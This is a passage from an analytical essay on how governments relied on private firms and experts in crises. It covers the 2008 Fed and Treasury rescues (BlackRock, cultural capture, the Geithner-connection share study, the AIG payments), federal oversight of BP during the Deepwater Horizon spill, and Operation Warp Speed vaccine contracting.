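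GAO found no case of a conflict of interest undermining a program's goals, but the checks were weak enough that one could have gone unnoticed. In December 2008 the New York Fed asked thirteen firms to disclose their conflicts in writing, and only five replied. One of the five reported none, and a company affiliated with it then borrowed from the program it was working on. The New York Fed's ethics officer learned of this two years later from a public list of borrowers. The accounting firm KPMG inspected major contractors for the New York Fed, in some cases more than a year into their contracts.

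The Treasury adopted stricter conflict-of-interest rules for its TARP contractors in January 2009. Contractors had to submit a written plan for managing conflicts, guarantee that their information was complete, and provide updates during the contract. GAO had recommended such a system the month before, which suggests that outside auditors can improve a rescue while it is under way.

In March 2020, twelve years after Bear Stearns, the New York Fed again relied on BlackRock when the pandemic disrupted bond markets and it needed to buy unfamiliar assets quickly. It hired the firm without competitive bidding to buy corporate bonds and commercial mortgage securities. The corporate bond program also bought exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of bonds, and BlackRock ran some of the largest. BlackRock agreed to charge nothing for managing these fund holdings and to return the fees that its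 own funds earned from them, which dealt with the most obvious conflict of interest.

### Kwak's theory of cultural capture

An official who is barred from owning a bank's shares may still admire bankers, and that admiration can influence her decisions. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, the legal scholar James Kwak (2014) uses this kind of influence to explain why American regulators so often sided with the banks in the two decades before the crisis. He argues that it works in three ways.

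Officials are more likely to adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group. Kwak cites an experiment in which Swiss army trainees trusted members of their own randomly assigned platoon more than members of other platoons. He also describes a visit by staff of a new consumer protection agency to a large financial company. An executive there introduced himself to an employee of the company's bank regulator, whom he mistook for one of the visitors, and the employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

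Status matters too. In one experiment, people researchers labeled "stars," supposedly for doing well in a trivia quiz, got better offers when bargaining over money. By the 1990s bankers had wealth and glamour, and many leading financial economists supported their case for free markets. A regulator who could not follow the mathematics might reasonably defer to a Nobel laureate, but might also enjoy taking the side that seemed sophisticated.

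People find it hard to act against those they meet regularly. In early 2011, the head of a US market regulator estimated that more than 90 percent of the 475 meetings his agency had held in five months were with large institutions and corporations. Kwak thinks such contact can affect even officials who don't want a job at a bank.

Kwak expects these influences to be strongest when a question is technical and the evidence is unclear, because people then rely on whom they trust. A financial crisis has both features, along with severe time pressure. But he acknowledges limits to what he can prove. Regulators may have favored deregulation because they sincerely believed it would make credit cheaper. Many economists shared that view, and presidents appointed officials who already held it. A terrible result also doesn't prove that a decision was bad when officials made it.

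He concludes that in most cases nobody will be able to show that cultural capture decided a policy, because people's beliefs always have several possible explanations. This seems right, and it is a serious weakness in the theory. Cultural capture can explain why regulators agree with banks, but so can honest persuasion. A better test would compare officials or firms that are alike except in their connections.

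### The market value of knowing Geithner

On November 21, 2008, news leaked that President-elect Barack Obama would nominate Geithner as Treasury Secretary. In *The Value of Connections in Turbulent Times* (2013), Acemoglu, Johnson, Kwak and colleagues examined what happened to the share prices of financial firms whose executives knew Geithner.

They measured firms' connections to Geithner in three ways: whether their executives had met him in 2007 or 2008, whether their executives belonged to the same nonprofit boards and groups as he did, and whether the firms were based in New York City. They then calculated each firm's cumulative abnormal return, which is the part of its share price change over several days that general market movements do not explain. Connected firms gained about 6 percent relative to other financial firms after the first full day of trading, and about 12 percent after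 ten trading days. The results were similar for all three measures, though somewhat weaker for New York City.

In January 2009 Geithner's unpaid taxes put his confirmation in doubt, and shares of firms connected to him fell. The fall was smaller than the earlier gain and less precisely estimated. But it is evidence against attributing the gain to an unrelated event in November, which would not predict a fall in January.

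One such event was the rescue of Citigroup, which the Federal Reserve agreed to support on November 23, the day before the first full day of trading after the leak. Acemoglu and colleagues report that their result does not depend on Citigroup or other very large banks. They also compared connected firms with others of similar size, profitability, debt and earlier share performance. Firms connected to Geithner did not show the same consistent pattern in earlier rescues, such as those of Bear Stearns and AIG. A gain of 12 percent is large for the United States. Acemoglu and colleagues cite earlier work by Fisman and colleagues, who estimated the value of ties to Vice President Dick Cheney as zero.

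These results show what investors expected, which may differ from what Geithner did. Investors could have been wrong, or they could have expected something fairly innocent, such as that Geithner would understand the problems of firms he knew. To establish favoritism, researchers would need evidence that connected firms later got better treatment than similar unconnected ones, which share prices from November 2008 cannot provide.

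Acemoglu and colleagues rule out corruption, since even Geithner's critics considered him honest. They also doubt that cultural capture explains the result, because an official who thought like a banker would favor the whole industry, or at least all the large banks, and the study compares similar firms. They prefer the explanation that officials in a crisis have to act quickly with little oversight, so they seek advice and staff from people they already know.

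The distinction is less clear than they suggest. A shared worldview would help connected and unconnected banks alike, but Kwak's third mechanism works through personal relationships and would favor the firms whose executives Geithner met. In practice, that mechanism is hard to distinguish from relying on acquaintances for advice. The study is therefore evidence against cultural capture through a shared worldview, but is compatible with cultural capture through personal relationships.

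### Paying AIG's trading partners in full

The most specific accusation concerns AIG. The company had sold banks credit default swaps, contracts similar to insurance, on securities backed largely by mortgages. As the securities lost value, AIG had to give the banks collateral in cash, and it ran out of cash in September 2008.

Neil Barofsky, the Special Inspector General for TARP, published an audit of the rescue in November 2009. He later told Congress that the New York Fed had expected private banks to save AIG and had no other plan (*Statement of Neil Barofsky*, 2010). When the private deal fell through, the New York Fed adopted the terms the bankers had been discussing, which included an effective interest rate above 11 percent and a stake of about 80 percent in the company for the lender. It had relied on the private sector's work without checking it, and within days officials realized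 that the interest was high enough to endanger AIG again.

In November the New York Fed decided to end many of the swaps through a new company, Maiden Lane III. The New York Fed lent it $24.3 billion, and AIG added $5 billion. Maiden Lane III bought the insured securities from the banks at their market value of about $27.1 billion, and the banks kept $35 billion in collateral that AIG had already paid them. In total, the banks received the securities' full face value, or par, of about $62 billion.

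New York Fed staff first tried to get a discount. Over two days they telephoned eight of the largest banks involved. The Swiss bank UBS offered to give up 2 percent if the others did the same, and the rest refused. On November 7 staff recommended paying in full, and Geithner agreed. GAO later found that the New York Fed had stopped trying before some of the banks had responded, according to Insurance Journal's *GAO Report Raises Questions About New York Fed in 2008 AIG Bailout* (2011). Another GAO report, *Financial Crisis*, notes that accounts of these attempts conflict, but concludes that the Federal Reserve's actions were generally consistent with existing law and policy.

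The New York Fed had several reasons for not pushing harder. The banks had a contractual right to full payment. The New York Fed was acting for AIG and thought it improper to use its power as a regulator to help one side of a private contract. It did not intend to let AIG go bankrupt and did not want to bluff. It also feared that rating agencies would interpret forced discounts as a sign of weaker support for AIG and downgrade the company. A staff report from the House Oversight Committee (2012) quotes the New York Fed's view that another downgrade "would have been catastrophic" and would probably have caused bankruptcy.

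The New York Fed also insisted on treating all the banks equally. Officials recalled that the French regulator would not let two French banks accept a discount, so no other bank could accept one. French regulators later told Barofsky's office that they had been open to further talks, though these would have had to be at a high level and probably include every bank. Barofsky accepted that the New York Fed's concerns were valid, but argued that together they produced a strategy that even Geithner admitted was unlikely to work.

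Timing mattered more than any of these reasons. On September 15, a bank that had bought protection from AIG might have had to wait in line in bankruptcy court. The rescue on September 16 reduced that risk, and by November it was clear that the government would not let AIG fail, so a bank that refused a discount could expect full payment. The New York Fed had most of its bargaining power before it made the loan, when it had no contingency plan and only hours to decide.

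Goldman Sachs said it refused a discount because it had sold similar protection to its clients and owed them the full amount, so it would have had to absorb any discount itself. It also said it had bought protection against AIG's failure. ProgramBusiness reported that the auditors questioned how well this would have worked, because Goldman might have struggled to sell the securities it would have been left with if AIG had collapsed. Goldman maintained that it had no direct exposure. If that was right, it could have refused a discount even before the rescue.

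Paulson's and Friedman's ties to Goldman made the payments look worse, but there is little evidence that officials meant to help Goldman. AIG (2009) reported that $5.6 billion from Maiden Lane III went to Goldman and $6.9 billion to the French bank Société Générale. The New York Fed's lawyers told Barofsky's office that Treasury officials had taken no part in the negotiations. The New York Fed's board of directors, which Friedman chaired, did approve the payments. This is the sort of appearance problem that GAO warned about in its review of directors' ties to finance, though it does not show that Friedman influenced the payments.

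The Federal Reserve initially refused to name the banks, saying that disclosure could destabilize AIG and the markets. AIG published the names in March 2009 after pressure from Congress and the public, and Barofsky found no sign of harm. Officials sometimes overestimated how badly markets would react, which is a reason to examine their other predictions of disaster more carefully.

### Capture, belief, law and fear

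Fear of a wider collapse best explains why the government rescued AIG. Lehman had failed the day before, and officials believed that AIG's failure would be much worse. Fear can also justify caution with the banks in November. If every bank had accepted UBS's 2 percent discount, the government would have saved about $1.2 billion. Suppose officials thought that threatening the banks carried a 5 percent chance of an AIG bankruptcy that would cost $100 billion. The threat's expected cost would be $5 billion, so even an official who disliked banks would do better to pay them in full.

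But that calculation applies to threats. Asking for another week, or having Geithner call the chief executives himself, would have been much less dangerous. Fear therefore better explains why the New York Fed did not threaten the banks than why it gave up after two days.

The law also limited officials, since the banks' contracts entitled them to the money. But in October the Treasury had lacked the legal power to force banks to take capital, and its pressure still got nine of them to do so. As Barofsky pointed out, the Federal Reserve had helped apply that pressure just weeks before it described a discount from AIG's trading partners as purely voluntary. The two cases differ, because the Treasury was offering banks cheap capital in October and the New York Fed was asking them to give up money in November. Still, the comparison shows that officials had some freedom in how they used their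 influence.

Officials' sincere beliefs explain several choices that might look like favors to the banks. Paulson's first plan would have directly helped banks' capital only if the Treasury overpaid for their assets, which a critic could call a gift. But he had long opposed public ownership of banks, and he accepted it when the plan proved too slow. Officials at the New York Fed called equal treatment a "core value," which is sensible for a central bank, though it also protected the banks from having to make concessions.

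Capture is the hardest explanation to test, and a person's career seems to predict it poorly. Paulson, the former head of Goldman, pressed the banks hard in October, though on terms they could afford. The New York Fed under Geithner, a career official, barely pressed them in November. Kwak's theory would help explain why officials gave up so quickly if their views of what was proper came partly from daily contact with bankers, but they could have reached the same views by reading contract law.

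Some of Kwak's remedies would help whichever explanation is right. He suggests recruiting regulators from more varied backgrounds and employing a "devil's advocate" to argue against an agency's preferred policy. At the New York Fed in November 2008, a devil's advocate could have asked easily answered questions, such as why staff had not waited for every bank to answer or whether anyone senior had called the French regulator.

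## BP and the government at the Deepwater Horizon well

During the bank rescues of 2008, the American government was short of expertise but could supply the money. When a BP well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, the government was short of almost everything it needed to respond. On April 20, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, the rig drilling the well, killed eleven people, and the rig sank two days later. Oil escaped from the well, called Macondo, 5,000 feet below the surface, where only remotely operated robots could reach it. The flow stopped on July 15.

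BP's mistakes had helped cause the blowout, but BP knew the well best and controlled most of the equipment that could close it. Because BP's penalty would depend on how much oil reached the sea, the company had more reason to stop the leak than to measure it.

### The law and the staff in Houston

American law requires a polluter to pay for an oil spill and clean it up, under federal direction. Congress strengthened this rule in the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska. The Clean Water Act lets the president direct both public and private efforts to remove the oil, and the Coast Guard now holds most of that power. Admiral Thad Allen led the national response to the Deepwater Horizon spill. His *National Incident Commander's Report* (U.S. Coast Guard, 2010) explains that the government deliberately keeps little spill equipment of its own, so that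 companies bear the cost of preparing for spills. Allen issued 17 directives to BP about stopping the flow, and Coast Guard commanders in the Gulf issued many more.

The arrangement saved taxpayers a lot of money. By September 19, BP had reportedly spent more than $9.5 billion on the response, while the federal oil spill fund had paid out just over $580 million. The fund could spend at most $1 billion per spill, so it could not have covered BP's spending. But the public never accepted BP's role. Many people thought BP was in charge and would put its shareholders first. Allen suggested that an independent person with no ties to shareholders might approve spending on a polluter's behalf, then withdrew the idea because he thought it distracted from a legal framework that worked.

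The government had the legal authority to direct BP, but doing so was hard in practice. The Minerals Management Service (MMS) was the only federal agency responsible for understanding deepwater wells. According to *Stopping the Spill*, a staff draft from President Obama's National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, MMS had at most four or five people overseeing BP's work in Houston. One worked more than 80 hours a week and still missed over half of the engineering meetings he was supposed to attend. Another thought the industry had ten times his agency's expertise. When senior Interior Department officials asked two MMS employees what they would do if the government took over, both said they would hire a major oil company.

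MMS and Coast Guard officials approved BP's procedures, first in Houston and then at the regional command in Louisiana. They checked for safety hazards and breaches of regulations but did not assess whether a procedure was likely to work or whether BP should try something else.

The government's fallback was therefore to depend on a different oil company. BP was liable for the damage and wanted the leak stopped, so it did not use this weakness to hold out for money. Its teams had an effectively unlimited budget. One contractor recalled that if a machine shop would not let them jump the line, "they bought the machine shop." The government's dependence gave BP control over which methods to try and which information to share.

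### The blowout preventer and the cofferdam

Source control means stopping or collecting oil at the well, as distinct from cleaning up oil that has already spread. BP and Transocean, which owned the rig, first used robots to try to close the blowout preventer, a 53-foot stack of valves on top of the well that should have sealed it. MMS officials in the companies' operations centers described themselves as observers. On April 23, Rear Admiral Mary Landry, the Coast Guard commander at the scene, said that the preventer seemed to have done its job. That afternoon, robots found oil coming from the broken end of the riser, the long pipe that had connected the well to the rig.

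Nearly ten days passed before a Transocean representative realized that the engineers had been working on the wrong part of the blowout preventer. Transocean had rearranged the preventer's plumbing without properly recording the change, so a control panel operated a test valve that could not stop the flow. BP gave up on the preventer around May 5. More inspectors in Houston might not have helped, because the companies' own records were wrong.

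BP also started drilling a relief well, which would meet the first well deep underground so that crews could plug it. Experts considered this the only reliable method, but it would take about 100 days. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar insisted on a second relief well as a backup, which was one of the few early decisions to come from the government.

BP proposed to lower a 98-ton steel dome, or cofferdam, over the larger leak and pipe the oil to a ship. The main danger was that gas and cold seawater would form hydrates, an icy slush that could block the dome. BP told Interior's leaders that the chance of success was "Medium/High." Doug Suttles, a senior BP executive, later said his engineers had put the chance at 50 percent at best, and outside experts told the National Commission's staff that most of the industry expected failure. Federal officials did not examine BP's plan for dealing with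 hydrates or its prediction of success.

BP had planned to pump warm water into the dome once it was in place, but on May 7 hydrates formed while crews were still moving it into position, and the dome began to float up towards the ships. Engineers regained control and set it down on the sea floor. Even without hydrates, the dome could not have removed about 85 percent of the oil, as BP had predicted, because the ship above could process at most 15,000 barrels a day, roughly a quarter of what the government later thought was escaping.

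### Where the estimate of 5,000 barrels came from

On April 24 BP and the Coast Guard announced that up to 1,000 barrels a day were leaking. According to another National Commission staff draft, *The Amount and Fate of the Oil*, the figure apparently came from BP without supporting documents. Four days later Landry raised the estimate to 5,000 barrels a day, which remained the official figure for a month.

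The new number came from a one-page note that a scientist at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) had sent without anyone asking for it. He had watched the oil leaving the riser and assumed a hole 40 centimeters wide, a speed of 15 centimeters a second, and a mixture that was half oil and half gas and other material. The calculation is short:

- The area of the hole is π × (0.20 m)², or about 0.126 square meters.
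- Multiplying by 0.15 meters a second gives about 0.019 cubic meters a second, or 10,200 barrels a day of the mixture.
- Half of that is about 5,100 barrels of oil a day.

The scientist thought the oil could be moving at anywhere from 7 to 30 centimeters a second, which would give about 2,400 to 10,200 barrels a day. His note left out a second leak, from a kink in the riser. He called his estimate very rough and meant it as a warning that the flow was several times the official 1,000 barrels a day. His superiors made the estimate the new official figure.

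Better methods required video that BP had not made public. On May 12 BP released thirty seconds of footage, and within a day three outside scientists had produced much higher estimates. Steven Wereley, a mechanical engineer at Purdue University, used software that follows individual billows in the plume from frame to frame. If half the mixture was oil, his result implied about 36,000 barrels a day from the end of the riser alone. BP told National Public Radio that nobody could estimate the flow accurately. It released video of the second leak five days later, and Wereley raised his figure to about 50,000.

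| Date in 2010 | Source of the estimate | Barrels of oil a day |
|---|---|---|
| April 24 | BP and the Coast Guard | Up to 1,000 |
| April 28 | Coast Guard, from the NOAA note | 5,000 |
| April 27 – May 1 | Outside scientists, from images and maps of the slick | 5,000–26,500 |
| May 13 | Outside scientists, from video of one leak | 10,000–50,000 |
| May 27 | Government's Flow Rate Technical Group | 12,000–25,000 |
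| June 10 | Flow Rate Technical Group | 20,000–40,000 |
| June 15 | Flow Rate Technical Group and Energy Secretary's team | 35,000–60,000 |
| August 2 | Government scientists, after closing the well | 62,000 at first, falling to 53,000 |

The Flow Rate Technical Group, which the government set up on May 19, included Wereley and other outside experts, yet its first estimate was also too low. The team that studied the video published only a range of minimums. A few of its members calculated maximums above 50,000 barrels a day, but the group considered these too unreliable to release. A separate team used data from a narrow tube that BP had inserted into the riser on May 16 to collect some of the oil. It calculated a minimum of 11,000 barrels a day, more than twice the old official figure, according to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Flow Rate Group Provides Preliminary Best Estimate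 Of Oil Flowing*. On May 25, a meter on the tube recorded 8,000 barrels a day while oil was still visibly escaping around it.

Coast Guard officials insisted that the low estimates had not affected the cleanup, because they had prepared for a worst case. This is plausible, since by early May BP had given them a worst-case figure of 60,000 barrels a day, which turned out to be close to the real flow. But the officials did not publish that figure, and the National Commission's staff heard that the White House budget office had refused NOAA permission to release its own worst-case models. The officials' argument also applies only to the cleanup. At the well, engineers needed to know the actual flow to choose a method that could overcome it.

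### The top kill

BP's first large attempt to stop the flow was the top kill, in which ships pump heavy drilling mud into the top of a well fast enough to force the oil back down. BP could add a "junk shot" of rubber and golf balls to clog the leaks. Both techniques were standard, but nobody had proved them in water this deep.

Pumping mud into the well could stop the oil only if the oil was not flowing too fast. Paul Tooms, BP's vice president of engineering, recalled that at the planned pumping rates the operation was unlikely to succeed against a flow of more than 15,000 barrels a day. Government engineers had modeled it using the official estimate of 5,000. On May 26, the day the operation began, a BP engineer told a senior official that it would not work if the flow was above 13,000. The official replied that a government team was about to announce a minimum estimate of 12,000 to 25,000.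 The engineer said there might be some margin, and BP went ahead with the Coast Guard's approval. One contractor on the operation maintained that the flow rate made no difference, but the National Commission's staff found nobody else who agreed.

BP's chief executive, Tony Hayward, publicly put the top kill's chance of success at 60 to 70 percent. An MMS employee who worked on the operation thought it was below 50 percent, and a contractor thought it was "tiny." The government's scientific advisers had worried that a junk shot might increase the pressure on the well. The day before the operation began, a BP manager assured them that a junk shot was no longer an option, but BP fired fifteen on the second day. On the third day BP pumped mud at up to 80 barrels a minute. That failed too, and BP and the government agreed to stop.

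The low flow estimate may have done more damage afterwards, when BP tried to explain the failure. One of the well's steel casings contained rupture disks, weak points designed to burst under pressure. BP argued that the disks had probably collapsed during the blowout and that the mud had escaped through them into the surrounding rock. If so, closing the well from the top could force oil out through the same holes and up through the sea floor, where nobody could contain it. BP had been considering placing a second blowout preventer on top of the first as its next step, but BP and the government now dropped that plan and turned to collecting the oil.

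Government engineers doubted that much mud had gone through the disks, but they found BP's explanation plausible and couldn't rule it out. Several government scientists later favored a simpler explanation, that the oil had been flowing much faster than 5,000 barrels a day and had pushed the mud back out. A better estimate in May might therefore have avoided the top kill and allowed an earlier attempt to cap the well. But it might have made little difference, because the damaged blowout preventer was leaning and officials worried about putting more weight on it. Still, by the government's final estimate, each week of delay released at least 370,000 barrels, minus what ships could collect.

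### Six weeks to build oversight

The government had begun looking for its own experts after the cofferdam failed. Engineers from the Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore national laboratories arrived in Houston in early May. Marcia McNutt, head of the U.S. Geological Survey, stayed there to oversee source control. On May 10 Obama told Energy Secretary Steven Chu, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, to form a scientific team. Chu phoned several prominent scientists the next day and asked them to be in Houston at 6:30 the following morning. They included Richard Garwin, who had helped design the first hydrogen bomb and later worked on putting out the Kuwaiti oil fires.

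These people were brilliant, but few of them knew deepwater wells, and they spent most of May learning about them. They also had no formal place in the command structure. The laboratory engineers worked on the eighteenth floor of BP's headquarters and the MMS staff on the third. One MMS employee spent more than two months in Houston without dealing with the laboratory team. BP answered requests for data but did not volunteer it, so officials had to know what to ask for.

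The role of government officials changed on the night of May 28, when Lars Herbst of MMS and Coast Guard Admiral Kevin Cook walked into a closed meeting where BP's engineers were trying to work out why the top kill had failed. Herbst and Cook said they had a right to be there, which surprised BP's staff because officials had apparently never insisted before. The government had possessed the power to direct BP since April, but there was less point in demanding to attend until it had people who could follow the discussion.

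From then on BP presented its plans to the government's scientists, who did their own analyses and pressed BP to prepare for the worst case. On June 19, about six weeks after Obama had asked Chu to form his team, the Coast Guard put this arrangement in writing. BP had to submit containment decisions for review before acting on them, with drawings and an account of what the equipment could and could not do.

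The reviews probably improved the effort to collect oil. On June 3 BP fitted a loose cap, the "top hat," over the cut riser, and within days it was sending nearly 15,000 barrels a day to a ship. On June 16 a second vessel began burning up to 10,000 more barrels a day, drawn through a side pipe on the blowout preventer, as Garwin had suggested on May 12. BP's leaders had twice predicted that they would soon capture the "vast majority" of the oil, and were wrong both times because they still underestimated the flow. BP's Richard Lynch said that only a shortage of suitable ships had held the company back. A senior Coast Guard official disagreed, saying that BP had not considered chartering ships from other companies until the government pushed it to.

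### Complaints from BP and advice from its rivals

Tooms complained to the National Commission's staff that the scientists had slowed the work. He believed that theoretical scientists think about risk differently from engineers, and that BP had the experience in managing it. Government officials were unconvinced because BP's well had just blown out. One described the company's earlier attitude as "hope for the best, plan for the best, expect the best."

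Tooms had a point about the drawbacks, and some of the government's own engineers agreed with him. Chu's advisers, most of whom took part by conference call, had the laboratory staff in Houston pursue ideas that proved impractical. Several of the staff cited a pressure gauge that the advisers wanted inside the top hat. The first gauge failed. The second tied up a robot for days and was probably clogged with hydrates, while teams from three national laboratories tried to interpret its readings.

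But the National Commission's staff describe the same gauge project as a success in their account of the flow rate. They credit readings from a top-hat sensor on June 13 with helping Chu's team reach its estimate of about 60,000 barrels a day, the first official figure close to the actual rate. The two drafts are hard to reconcile completely. The sensor may have worked well enough at first and failed later, or the estimate may have depended more on the other data that the team combined with the readings. Either way, the laboratory staff's complaint leaves out a result that may have justified the effort.

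Officials also sought advice from BP's competitors. BP had been consulting them since early May, when Exxon, Shell and ConocoPhillips sent people to a meeting in Houston. From mid-June the government held its own conference calls with industry experts, often with thirty or more people on the line and no agenda. One participant found out only afterwards that he had been talking to Chu. The competitors had the knowledge the government lacked, but they rarely saw BP's confidential data and worried about being sued if their advice went wrong. BP thought the competitors had a conflict of interest, and some officials took what they said "with a grain of salt."

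Fear of liability could make advice too cautious. In July Pat Campbell, an executive whose company owned one of BP's well-control contractors, wrote to BP opposing a plan to pump mud into the closed well. According to Tooms, Campbell said privately that he only wanted to protect his company in case the operation failed. The commission's staff could not confirm this. BP carried out the operation in early August, and it worked.

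### The decision to keep the well closed

BP's engineers had discussed a tight-fitting cap within a week of the blowout. The capping stack they eventually built was a smaller blowout preventer that could bolt onto the old one and shut the well completely. Because of the rupture disks, officials first wanted to know whether closing the well might cause a worse leak underground. They also pushed BP to fit two pressure sensors accurate to within 2 pounds per square inch (psi). The only sensor on the original preventer could be off by as much as 400 psi.

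A team led by scientists from the national laboratories and the U.S. Geological Survey estimated that about 100,000 barrels would have to escape into the rock before oil reached the sea floor. The government set the limit at 20,000 barrels and agreed with BP in advance how to interpret the pressure after closing the stack:

| Pressure in the closed well | Likely meaning | Agreed response |
|---|---|---|
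| Below 6,000 psi | Major damage to the well | Reopen within 6 hours |
| 6,000–7,500 psi | A moderate leak, or a reservoir that had lost much of its oil | Keep closed for up to 24 hours |
| Above 7,500 psi | Little risk of a leak | Keep closed for the full 48 hours |

BP finished installing the stack on July 12. The next day, about two hours before the test was due to start, Exxon and Shell warned of risks that neither BP nor the government had considered. Allen delayed the test for 24 hours while officials called other experts, who thought the risks were manageable. BP then lost another day repairing a leak in the stack. It closed the well on the afternoon of July 15, and oil stopped flowing into the Gulf.

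The pressure settled just above 6,600 psi, in the uncertain range. One government scientist calculated that this could mean a leak of about 3,500 barrels a day into the rock. Within an hour and a half Chu's advisers agreed that BP should reopen the well, and Garwin feared it was already too late. BP wanted to keep it closed, and Herbst, the MMS official, agreed. Admiral Cook then reminded everyone that they had already decided to wait up to 24 hours at this pressure. At 3,500 barrels a day, the leak would have taken almost six days to reach the government's limit, so waiting overnight was a fairly modest risk if the estimate was right.

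During the night Paul Hsieh, a U.S. Geological Survey scientist in California, built a model of the reservoir from a colleague's cellphone photograph of the pressure readings. BP had warned staff not to share the data widely because it could affect share prices. The expected pressure of 7,500 psi had been based on an incomplete understanding of the reservoir's shape and on readings from the old preventer's unreliable gauge. Using accurate readings from the new sensors and a flow of 55,000 barrels a day, Hsieh's model explained the lower pressure without a significant leak. BP presented its own explanation the next morning. The well stayed closed, though participants disagree about which presentation mattered more.

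BP was right that night, and most of the government's distinguished advisers were wrong. With only BP's word to rely on, officials might well have ordered the company to start releasing oil again. Hsieh's model let them check BP's advice and accept it. The written rules mattered just as much, because they gave him the night to do the work.

### What BP told Congress and investors

Once the well was closed, scientists could measure its pressure directly. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Scientific Teams Refine Estimates of Oil Flow from BP's Well* (2010) put the total oil flow at about 4.9 million barrels, of which BP had captured about 800,000.

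Investigators later found that BP's engineers had known the flow was probably far above 5,000 barrels a day. In January 2013 BP pleaded guilty to fourteen criminal counts, including eleven of manslaughter and one of obstructing Congress, and a judge sentenced it to pay $4 billion. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BP Exploration and Production Inc. Pleads Guilty*, BP admitted that a senior executive had withheld documents from the House of Representatives and manipulated estimates to make the flow look smaller. BP's engineers were using more sophisticated methods at the time and getting much higher estimates.

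The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2012) also accused BP of misleading investors by citing a flow of 5,000 barrels a day in three official filings while holding internal data that suggested the flow could be as high as 146,000. BP agreed to pay a $525 million penalty to settle the case. In one of the filings, BP attributed the figure of 5,000 to NOAA. The government had adopted a rough guess as its official estimate, which gave BP a respectable source for a number that BP's own data did not support.

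Prosecutors identified the executive as David Rainey, a former BP vice president for exploration in the Gulf, and charged him separately. At his trial in June 2015, the judge dismissed the charge of obstructing Congress and the jury acquitted him of lying to investigators, although BP had admitted that one of its executives misled Congress.

BP continued to argue that the government's total of 4.9 million barrels was 20 to 50 percent too high. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana (2015) heard twelve days of evidence in 2013 on the amount of oil and on BP's efforts to stop the flow. It found that 3.19 million barrels had entered the Gulf and that BP had not been grossly negligent in those efforts, as MarineLink's *BP on Gulf Oil Spill Trial* reported. The court (2016) later noted that ships had collected another 0.81 million barrels before the oil reached the sea.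 Together these come to 4 million barrels, so the government's total was a little over 20 percent too high and BP's criticism was partly right. But 4 million barrels over 87 days is still about 46,000 a day, nine times the figure BP had defended in May.

### Containment companies and federal drills

The commission's staff concluded that neither the industry nor the government had been ready for a deepwater blowout. They suggested requiring companies to show in advance how they would stop one. They also suggested that the government employ more petroleum engineers and require better gauges on blowout preventers. BP, they noted, was one of the largest companies in the world and had still needed 87 days to stop the blowout. A smaller operator could not have afforded the same effort, so it might have to join others in paying for the equipment. In its final recommendations, the National Commission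 added that the industry would have to police itself, since regulation alone would not be enough.

Oil companies had already started to pool equipment. In July 2010, within days of the well's closure, Exxon, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell announced what became the Marine Well Containment Company, which keeps capping stacks and collection equipment ready on the Gulf Coast. A group of mostly smaller operators formed a second organization, now called HWCG, around two of the vessels that had collected or burned oil at Macondo. The government made access to such equipment a condition of drilling in deep water, so officials no longer have to wait for an operator that loses control of a well to invent a cap.

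Federal regulators tested both organizations with live drills. In 2012 they had Shell and the Marine Well Containment Company lower a capping stack to a simulated wellhead in nearly 7,000 feet of water, and in 2013 HWCG did the same with another operator in about 5,000 feet. Both organizations still kept equipment ready in the mid-2020s, but neither has had to use it on a blowout the size of Macondo. A drill can show that crews are able to deliver and attach a cap, but it is a poorer test of how well officials can judge whether a capped well will hold, which was the harder question they faced on the night of July 15.

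## Vaccine makers, Operation Warp Speed and secret contract terms

In early 2020 governments needed a COVID-19 vaccine that did not exist yet, whereas the oil industry had already owned most of the ships and tools that closed the Macondo well. Drug companies had the scientists, the production methods and most of the factories. Unlike BP, they had not caused the emergency and had no legal duty to end it, so governments had to buy their help, often competing with each other.

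Governments secured COVID-19 vaccines mainly through advance purchase agreements, which are contracts to buy a product before regulators have approved it or anyone has made it. Such a contract has to settle who loses money if the vaccine fails, who gets the first doses if it works, and who compensates people it injures. Governments accepted very different terms and kept many of them secret.

### How Operation Warp Speed bought capacity

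Most vaccine candidates fail, so a company usually tests a vaccine in stages and builds a production line only when the results look good. This limits the company's losses but takes years. Operation Warp Speed, which the US health and defense departments launched in May 2020, paid companies to do several of these steps at once. If a vaccine failed its trials, the government would lose most of the money it had spent on that vaccine.

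The program deliberately chose vaccines that worked in different ways, as GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) explains. It backed six, two from each of three technologies. Moderna and Pfizer used messenger RNA, which gives the body's cells instructions for making a viral protein. AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson (J&J) used a harmless virus to carry the instructions, while Novavax and a partnership of Sanofi and GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) supplied the protein itself. If each technology had an independent 50 percent chance of working, there would be an 87.5 percent chance that at least one worked. The chances weren't fully independent, because a virus that is hard to vaccinate against could have caused all three to fail, but backing several still made total failure less likely.

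Companies started large-scale manufacturing while their trials were still running. The government also reserved factories directly through the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the health agency that develops emergency medicines. BARDA awarded nearly $900 million to two manufacturing partners without competition. According to Citeline's *How BARDA Locked Up COVID-19 Vaccine Manufacturing Capacity For Operation Warp Speed*, BARDA said it had to secure the capacity before the private sector could "capture" it. Moving this fast had a downside, as one of the partners, Emergent BioSolutions, contaminated a batch of J&J's vaccine at its Baltimore plant in early 2021 and ruined up to 15 million doses.

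Officials also helped the companies get skilled workers they lacked. They sped up visas for foreign technicians who could install equipment, and the military lent quality-control staff to two factories. GAO found that Pfizer and Moderna had released 63.7 million doses by the end of January 2021, about a third of what they were due to supply by the end of March.

### Contracts through an intermediary

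Normal federal purchasing rules govern how agencies compare bids, check costs and protect the public's rights. For some research and prototypes, Congress lets agencies use "other transaction agreements", which are contracts outside most of these rules. Warp Speed placed many of its agreements through Advanced Technology International (ATI), a private firm that managed a group of companies and academics for the military. The group had existed since 2016 to develop medical defenses against threats to troops, and WBGO (2020) reported that Pfizer and Novavax had only recently joined.

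The Army asked the group's members for proposals on June 9, 2020, evaluated them, and chose Pfizer. By late July it was asking ATI to issue Pfizer a fixed-price agreement, as a letter from the Army Contracting Command (2020) shows. In those roughly six weeks, the government also had to judge whether a company could make a kind of vaccine that no regulator had ever approved.

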